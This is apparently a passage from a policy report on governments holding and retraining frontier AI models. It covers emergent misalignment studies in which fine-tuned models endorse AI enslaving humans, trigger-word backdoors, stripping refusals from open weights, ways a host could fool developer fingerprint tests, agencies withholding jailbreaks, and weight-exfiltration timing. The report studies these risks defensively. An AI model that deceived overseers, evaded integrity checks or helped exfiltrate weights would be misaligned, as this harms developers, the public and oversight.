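Retraining can also change behaviour that has little to do with refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its answers to questions unrelated to code also sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice or praise for Nazi ideology. On a selected set of these questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

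In control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. The researchers hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself. If so, a military cyber unit that trains a model on exploitable code should keep in each example the request that explains why someone wanted the code.

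The retrained models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so an agency that checked only for refusals after retraining would probably pass such a model. Betley and colleagues also made versions that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt, which would be even harder to detect.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a larger set of prompts, then tried 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion weights, training each one twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once, and the gpt-oss family never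 did.

Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights. The leading closed models on classified networks are probably at least that large, so this threshold is not very reassuring for those networks. The threshold may also apply only to insecure code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%. Training on bad medical advice or reckless sports recommendations has had similar effects on much smaller models.

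Schreiber and Goldstein think careful training can avoid most of the problem, because the models learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still normal. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had studied the same question in a smaller model and doubted that stopping early would be enough.

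Early stopping may also be an incomplete remedy. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three other remedies reduced the misalignment, but some still appeared in particular contexts, including entirely harmless ones.

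Small details of the training data can greatly affect the results of retraining. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of the apparent correction came from a difference in answer length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could make a model misaligned, correct it and make it misaligned again.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation, in which the amount of misalignment depends on how far a prompt is from the training data. The original study also found worse answers when a question's format resembled the training examples. An agency can therefore start by concentrating its tests on prompts that look like its own training documents.

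Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry which retrains a model to refuse less could end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. The original control experiments by Betley and colleagues are evidence against this, since models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply but did not become broadly misaligned. Training material that conceals its harmful content, such as disinformation presented as honest answers, would be more worrying.

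### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that publishes its weights has to assume that somebody will retrain the model to do harm. OpenAI did such retraining itself before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with a skilled team and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no unsafe prompts but kept its general abilities, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

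OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, the model it had delivered to Los Alamos. Gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. The two were about equal on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. Part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from no longer refusing to answer. The extra training improved its cybersecurity performance only slightly, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

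OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was below that level too.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open model whose developer has reported such a test before release. But the result applies to one model from 2025, and more capable models may not pass. The imagined team was also weaker than a government in one important way, because it could use only data that a private group could collect. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original data might make the model more capable.

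OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss. The researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without the reduction, and found little difference in biology, so the remaining text was evidently still plenty to learn from.

### Attempts to make safeguards permanent

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that later retraining can't easily undo its refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, some accidental and some deliberate. The researchers scored how harmful the models' answers were from 0 to 1, and counted only attempts that lowered a model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model, defended or not, reached at least 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

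They also explain why such defences often look better in the papers that introduce them. Inventors report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best ones last several hundred when other teams test them. This can happen without dishonesty, because a defence that works against one set of training choices may fail against another, and an attacker can keep trying until something works.

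Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying ability in place, so weakening the refusals is enough to make that ability available again, as OpenAI's biology tests showed. If a model never learned a subject, removing its refusals does not expose any knowledge of it, and whoever holds the weights has to teach it the subject to gain that ability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They filtered such material out of the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion fragments of text. The stricter filter removed documents flagged by a list of suspicious terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. The gentler filter also used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less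 than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million fragments of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles also had no effect on the filtered models, though it quickly undid one of the added defences. But the attempt took only about 17 hours on two AI chips, which any government could afford, and a determined holder of the weights could continue for much longer.

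The newest method does more than filter the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data but set some aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting these documents. The researchers then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the amounts in millions of fragments.

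| Size of model (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone, and the advantage grew with size. This is encouraging, because most defences haven't shown such a trend. But two million fragments is only about 1.5 million words, or perhaps 300 journal articles. The model's original training used about 20 fragments per weight, so the share needed to undo the suppression was:

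2.09 million ÷ (20 × 1.03 billion) ≈ 0.0001

That is 0.01%. But the suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one at answering medical questions for some time after this point, so matching the predictions did not restore everything.

Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the wording of medical papers, which a model can learn quickly. Medicine is also a much broader subject, and some of it will remain in the documents a filter keeps. Nobody has published either experiment on a model as large as those on the Pentagon's networks.

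Results are also mixed outside language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering removed the targeted abilities from protein models with little other damage, but that the effect did not necessarily survive retraining.

Filtering also requires developers to label the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions of others, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes as the main obstacle. The paper explores confining a subject to one part of the weights during training so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), so the closed models on classified networks probably have such gaps too.

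### When the holder has the missing documents

Filtering works best against people who can't easily replace what the developer removed. A nuclear weapons laboratory can replace it with something better, because its archives contain details that were never on the public internet. It also employs experts who could turn those archives into good training examples and check what the model had learned.

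A government may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a short passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. One of the defences added after training could block this, but no combination they tried withstood both retraining and supplied passages. Applications on classified networks already give the model extracts from secret files, so a government would fill the gaps in a filtered model through normal use.

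This can be an advantage if the government's use is legitimate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let only trusted users connect the model to a library that contains it. Someone who stole the weights without the library would then get a much less dangerous model than if the developer had trained that knowledge into the weights.

Filtering the training data does almost nothing, though, to enforce the limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. A model needs no forbidden knowledge to search Americans' phone records or pick out a truck in drone video, only the skills it uses to find a late delivery in a spreadsheet or a crack in a photograph of a bridge. A developer couldn't remove those skills without ruining the model. The remaining safeguards are contracts, refusals and outside filters, and whoever holds the weights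 can change the refusals and filters.

### Could the developer find out afterwards?

Retraining changes a model's weights and therefore the cryptographic hash of the file that stores them. Checking a very large model takes time, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a way to hash it in pieces, which identifies the parts that have changed and avoids repeating the work on the rest.

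A developer can also sign a list of the hashes of all the files that make up a model. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of an attack on models' memory components, includes a program that checks a model's files against such a list before the model loads and rejects the model if any file is missing, altered or extra. Extra files matter because retraining can leave the original weights unchanged and store its changes in a small additional file. In a test on a full-size model, the program identified exactly the six tables of numbers that the attack had changed. It can't detect changes made after the check, while the model is running.

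For a developer outside the network, the harder problem is getting an honest result. It could send test questions whose answers are likely to change if anyone alters the model. But *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) shows that the more sensitive these questions are to changes in the model, the more they differ from ordinary ones. Its detectors identified the test questions almost perfectly when the developer's testing system was known. A dishonest host could then use an untouched copy to answer the test questions and the altered one to answer all other questions. On a classified network, the developer usually can't send questions unless somebody inside agrees to pass them on.

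A changed hash also doesn't show whether the change did any harm, because teaching a model Army acronyms alters the hash just as removing its refusals does. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a more informative check, in which the model's holder proves mathematically that the new model differs from the original only by an agreed kind of update. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, which would suit an agency that had trained on secret documents. But it limits only the form of the change, not its purpose. Most of the retrained models that Cao and colleagues studied had received small, restricted updates of the type such an agreement might allow, and many of them still lost much of their tendency to refuse.

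If an altered copy leaked, the developer might be able to recognise it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test of whether one model descends from another, which a hash can't show when the files differ. The test requires access to the weights, so the developer can't use it while the copy is still inside the network.

All these checks need either a cooperative holder or hardware that the holder can't override. A contract could require cooperation, but the public parts of the contracts for classified networks don't show whether any does. OpenAI's promise to the Pentagon to supply only models with safety training doesn't commit the Pentagon to leaving that training intact. The gpt-oss licence requires people who pass on a modified copy to mark the changed files, but an agency that keeps its copy to itself doesn't have to disclose its changes.

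To be useful, a reporting duty would have to be fairly specific. It could require the agency to record the model's hash at each installation. It could also require the agency to tell the developer's cleared staff when it retrains a model, the general purpose of the retraining, and the new version's results on an agreed set of tests. Those tests would need to cover more than refusals, since a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse harmful requests. The agency could report all this without disclosing its documents or prompts.

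Such a duty would help most with accidents. An agency that wanted its model to stay safe would have good reason to report a change and ask for help, and the developer could then warn other customers about the training method that caused the problem. But if an agency had removed the refusals on purpose, it could hide the change by sending the developer the hash of an unmodified copy.

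## Government testing of models with classified knowledge

An agency that holds a copy of a model can test it in secret. US agencies have also tested models with the developers' agreement, because developers know how they trained their models and can change them, while the government knows which answers would actually help somebody build a weapon.

### Why Anthropic couldn't mark the answers itself

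In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to find out whether Claude could help people develop nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of it. That November, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) revealed the tests, a few weeks after President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

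Anthropic's staff can check Claude's answers about reactors against a textbook, but they have no public reference for checking its answers about nuclear weapons design. American law classes this information as restricted data, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes as "born secret". It is classified from the moment somebody works it out, even if no official has seen it.

If a model gave an Anthropic employee without the right clearance a plausible answer about the shape of a bomb component, the employee couldn't tell whether it was correct, and a government expert wouldn't be free to say. Even a "no" would reveal something, because a person who collected enough of them could narrow down the right answer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that, for weapons of mass destruction in general, governments have to help test the safeguards because much of the relevant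 knowledge is classified.

Anthropic's announcement left out how often Claude gave a dangerous answer and whether NNSA had its own copy of the weights. Besides testing Claude, NNSA had been working with Anthropic to find safe ways to use it in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

### From secret tests to a classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the tests had led to a classifier that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The two sides built it without NNSA handing over secrets or Anthropic handing over its users' conversations:

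1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs that separate weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated artificial ones, some harmful and some innocent, and ran them through the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
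4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the innocent ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Since all its mistakes were missed harmful prompts, these figures reveal the share of harmful prompts in the test, h:

h × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were innocent. Anthropic suggested on the strength of this result that the classifier would leave legitimate discussions alone, but the test was too small to show that. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations would still have about a 45% chance of getting through 80 of them without a mistake:

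0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

On a service with millions of users, 1% would be a great many false alarms.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic caught these errors with another tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. These detections are better evidence than the artificial test in one respect, because nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. Anthropic did not give detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

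Anthropic also can't tell whether NNSA's list is complete. NNSA might have left out a warning sign because naming it would have revealed a secret, and a test based on NNSA's own examples might not expose the gap. Still, Anthropic got a filter it could not have built alone, and it offered the method to other developers through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the CAISI agreements allow

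The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests AI models for national security risks. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

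The agreements allow classified testing. NIST says only that they "support" it, while Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments".

NIST also confirmed that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. This improves testing, because when an ordinary model refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it could have planned one for someone who found a way past the refusal.

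NIST did not disclose who holds these versions. For an unclassified test, the developer could keep the model on its own servers and give CAISI a special account. That arrangement would not work with secret prompts, so a classified test of a model without safeguards probably requires somebody to install a copy that refuses very little on a machine approved for classified information. NIST did not identify who would run the machine, who could copy the weights or when anyone would have to delete them. Evaluators from other agencies may also take part, so a fairly large number of people could have access.

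The public terms are just as vague about what CAISI must tell the developer. NIST described the agreements as supporting "information-sharing" and "voluntary product improvements". Developers can evidently expect to hear about some problems and may decide whether to fix them. NIST mentioned no requirement that CAISI report every weakness and no deadline for reporting.

### The NSA's part

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave much of the work on cyber risks to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying and cybersecurity agency. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls for a classified benchmark to measure how good models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then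 give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them.

The order does not oblige developers to give the NSA unreleased models, although Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies cannot opt out of the agency's oversight. One clause also rules out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement. The NSA must still build its benchmark whatever the companies do, and it could test any model it can buy or download.

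| | NNSA and Anthropic | CAISI agreements | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified testing | In a secure environment | Allowed | The benchmark is classified |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Not disclosed | Frequently supplied | Not specified |
| Who holds the test version | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not specified, though access is subject to security, use and confidentiality terms |
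| What the developer gets back | Warning signs and checks on the classifier's labels | Some information; no published duty to report everything | Assessments "as appropriate" |

The White House finished the detailed framework in August but showed it only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it, described in Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The framework may well settle who holds the test copies and what the testers report, but if so, only the government and the companies know the answer.

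### When a weakness is worth keeping

NNSA had good reason to help Anthropic, since it does not want chatbots to teach people how to design nuclear weapons. The NSA's interests are more mixed. Its testers might find a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training, and the same prompt might work on other companies' models, including Chinese ones that a foreign army uses. If the NSA reports the prompt, the developer can protect its customers by training the next version to resist it, but other developers may learn of the prompt and do the same, and the NSA could then no longer use it against their models.

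NNSA's method of sharing would also be harder to apply to a trick that defeats a model's refusals. NNSA could describe the signs of a weapons project without describing a weapon. For a trick like this, the developer most needs the wording that works, so it is difficult for testers to help much without revealing it. If the testers found the trick while using classified prompts, somebody would also have to write an unclassified version before an engineer without a clearance could read it.

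The NSA has faced this choice with ordinary software. For years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying instead of reporting it, which left the flaw there for others to find. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. Weeks later, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It creates nothing similar for weaknesses in AI models. The assessments that agencies share "as appropriate" cover a model's ability to conduct cyber operations, so a developer could receive one without learning how the testers got past the model's safeguards.

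The NSA also has uses for a capable model. Its director commands the military's cyber forces as well, and the agency is helping study how to put leading commercial models on the most highly classified systems, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. If a model finds software flaws quickly, the NSA has reason both to report it as a danger and to use it. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

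The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They could catch a badly designed test, but they depend on the government and would be bound by the same secrecy, so they would be poorly placed to object if the NSA chose to keep a weakness secret.

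Outsiders can see less of the testing than they could before. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to the White House about the pause at the end of that month. CAISI still had not resumed publication in November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. In October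 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported a plan to move three of its senior officials there.

Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. A published report lets a developer's customers and rivals learn of a problem even if the developer would rather ignore it. Without one, they have to rely on the developer to act on what the testers tell it.

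### What agreement adds to a test

The government doesn't need an agreement with the developer to test a model it already has on its own machines, so the developer may not know about the tests or learn the results. Acceptance tests, such as the Pentagon's tests of Claude Gov, are a partial exception because the developer knows about them and gets some feedback.

A developer that consents to testing can provide an unreleased model, remove the filters, explain how it trained the model and help the testers tell a real danger from a fault in the test. An agency testing a local copy by itself would have to retrain the model to weaken its refusals, which might damage the abilities it wanted to measure. It would also be testing a model that had already been installed, whereas a developer can fix an unreleased one before anyone relies on it.

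Agreeing to a test also lets the developer set limits. The terms can restrict the test to certain risks, end access after 30 days, forbid retraining and require the testers to delete the weights. If the government breaks these terms, the developer has grounds to complain, but it would first have to learn of the breach, and it can't see what happens on a closed network even during an agreed test.

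The limits apply to the test and may not apply to the rest of the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has models from several of the same companies on its classified networks. After the 30 days, NSA staff might be able to keep looking for weaknesses in the released version on those networks.

A promise to report findings has a similar limit. Anthropic could see that NNSA was giving it useful help, because the classifier needed information from NNSA to work. But if testers report nine weaknesses and withhold a tenth, the developer can't tell from the reports that one is missing.

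The advantage of unannounced testing is that the developer can't train its model for the test, and the agency finds out how an ordinary copy behaves for ordinary users. A government could run both announced and unannounced tests, and report the results of the unannounced ones afterwards if it were willing to admit to having run them.

A developer's consent also means less when refusing is risky. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order with its voluntary framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled access to both. The administration said it feared cyberattacks and use by Chinese or Russian intelligence, but Anthropic described the concerns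 as unspecified, according to PBS, and fears that general give a developer little to fix.

Anthropic released newer versions of both models in November. At the end of September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can still decline the government's tests, but the officials requesting them recently forced a competitor to withdraw its best models.

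## Protecting the weights from theft on government hardware

A foreign intelligence service that wanted a leading American model could try to steal the weights from the developer, a cloud company or a classified network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand fragments of text. The thief could also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests, or avoid that work by stealing one of the copies with reduced safeguards that developers give CAISI.

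### What isolation prevents and what it adds

A hacker abroad can probe an internet-connected data centre for months, trying stolen passwords and looking for unpatched software. An air gap removes that route, and guards and locked rooms make it hard to reach the machines in person. A spy who gets inside a classified network may prefer to take war plans, which are much smaller files than the model's weights.

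But isolated networks aren't perfectly isolated. Many secret and top-secret networks test their isolation by running software that keeps trying to reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. Most of these events may be brief and harmless, but an attacker with software already inside could wait for one. USB drives are a common way in. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malicious software that had used them to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. In 2008, malicious software infected Pentagon computers from a drive that someone had found in a car park on a Middle Eastern base. An attacker can also break an important service and hope that the staff, in a hurry to repair it, connect something they shouldn't.

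Insiders are harder to defend against than intruders. Every site needs administrators and technicians, and some of them can reach the machines that hold the weights. Security clearances lower the chance that one of them works for a foreign power, but Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for years while holding one. RAND cites a Pentagon report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases, so presumably nobody had in most cases.

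The clearance process also assesses loyalty to the country, not to the developer. If a commander tells an administrator to make a second copy of a model for another unit, the administrator may be helping to break a contract, but probably won't think of it as theft.

Thieves could also take the weights from forgotten copies, such as backups or a temporary copy that an engineer made for a test. Companies have thrown out hard drives without properly destroying the data, and in 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street with the airport's security plans on it. Classified sites have stricter disposal rules, but staff can't apply them to copies they have forgotten.

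A classified network can be safer than the developer's own data centre and still make theft more likely overall, because the developer keeps its original copy. Suppose that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and a 0.5% chance at each of six classified copies. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.995⁶ ≈ 4.9%

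These percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so each additional copy adds some risk, however well guarded it is, unless it replaces a less secure one.

The developer may never learn that its weights were stolen from a classified network, because it can't see the logs and an agency that discovered the theft might classify that information.

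### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and basic encryption |
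| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, which even authorised users can't simply read |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation, armed guards, and nobody alone with the machines |

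Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. This makes classified data centres awkward to grade. Some government sites already have the protection SL5 calls for, which is equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence. But if an administrator at such a site can open and copy the weights file, the site doesn't meet SL3.

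RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 50 people should have direct access to the weights on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. Some experts insisted on an aggressive cut in the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A government deployment adds a second group of people with access, whom the developer doesn't choose.

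The Pentagon's impact levels grade a cloud's fitness to hold government data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, builds on IL6 and adds many requirements. An IL6 authorisation therefore does not show that a cloud could keep a model's weights from a determined foreign state.

### How close developers are to the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, and up to a billion dollars.

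Their draft keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Only approved and digitally signed programs can run there. Engineers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft concentrates on protections that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because a developer can't add them quickly once it decides a model needs them.

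Government sites would have some advantages in vetting and encryption. The draft's vetting scheme is meant to come as close to government clearances as a private company can, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that this is close enough. Government agencies and their contractors can also use encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft. The best protection may therefore combine a government building and government vetting with the developer's knowledge of which operations on a model could leak its weights.

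Outsiders know little about where each developer stands today. In *Security*, a presentation on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail SL2, but expected this to become less common. Developers' written commitments aren't very reassuring either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Preventing theft was only one of many topics, and the scores measure what companies promised, so a company might protect its weights better than its policy suggests.

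A developer that believed it had reached SL5 would also struggle to prove it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that no commercial testing service can fully imitate the most capable states. They propose that governments run such tests, using what those governments know about real attackers. Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, so they have an interest in promoting more testing, but here they are admitting a limit of their own industry.

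Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, but Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem. One likely reason is that the developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. Hospitals, for example, would suffer if the thief used the model to attack them.

Along with the weights, a developer hands over the software that runs the model, which can reveal methods that took years to develop. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out five similar levels for protecting this know-how. A person can pass on some of it in a short conversation, which a limit on file transfers doesn't prevent.

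### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time to send it out depends on the connection:

At 10 gigabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

Data centres normally have fast connections, and a thief could copy the whole model over one before anyone read the first alert. At 450 megabytes an hour, the copying would take three months, which gives security staff time to notice. An hour-long accidental connection at that speed would leak less than 0.05% of the model.

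A language model's answers are mostly text and take up far less space than its weights, so a connection too slow for stealing the whole model can still carry a lot of useful work. The speed limit has to be physical, such as a cable that can't carry more, because an attacker who controls the software could raise a limit set there. Thiergart and colleagues rely on such a limit to stop the theft of a whole model even if every alarm fails. On a classified network, the slow connection would go between the machines that hold the weights and the rest of the network, where the analysts are.

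The cap has to be tighter than this arithmetic suggests. A thief could store each weight in four bits instead of eight, which halves the file and usually leaves a decent model. Part of a model may also be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, which cuts the 93 days to about nine.

For SL4, RAND gives the example of letting out no more than 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes. At about four bytes per fragment of text, 10,000 users would share:

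50 billion ÷ 4 = 12.5 billion fragments a year

Each user would get about 5,000 fragments per working day, or roughly 3,700 words, which is enough for someone who asks the model a few questions. An AI agent writing code at 50 fragments a second would use that up in under two minutes. Compressing the text would help, but a military that wants to run many agents would need to raise the cap or run the agents next to the weights. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

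None of this stops somebody from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out. The drive plugs in on the inner side of the cap, so the cap doesn't slow the copying. A fast drive can write a gigabyte a second, so copying the whole model would take about 17 minutes. A memory card the size of a fingernail can also hold the whole model. An air gap doesn't help either, since the thief never uses a network.

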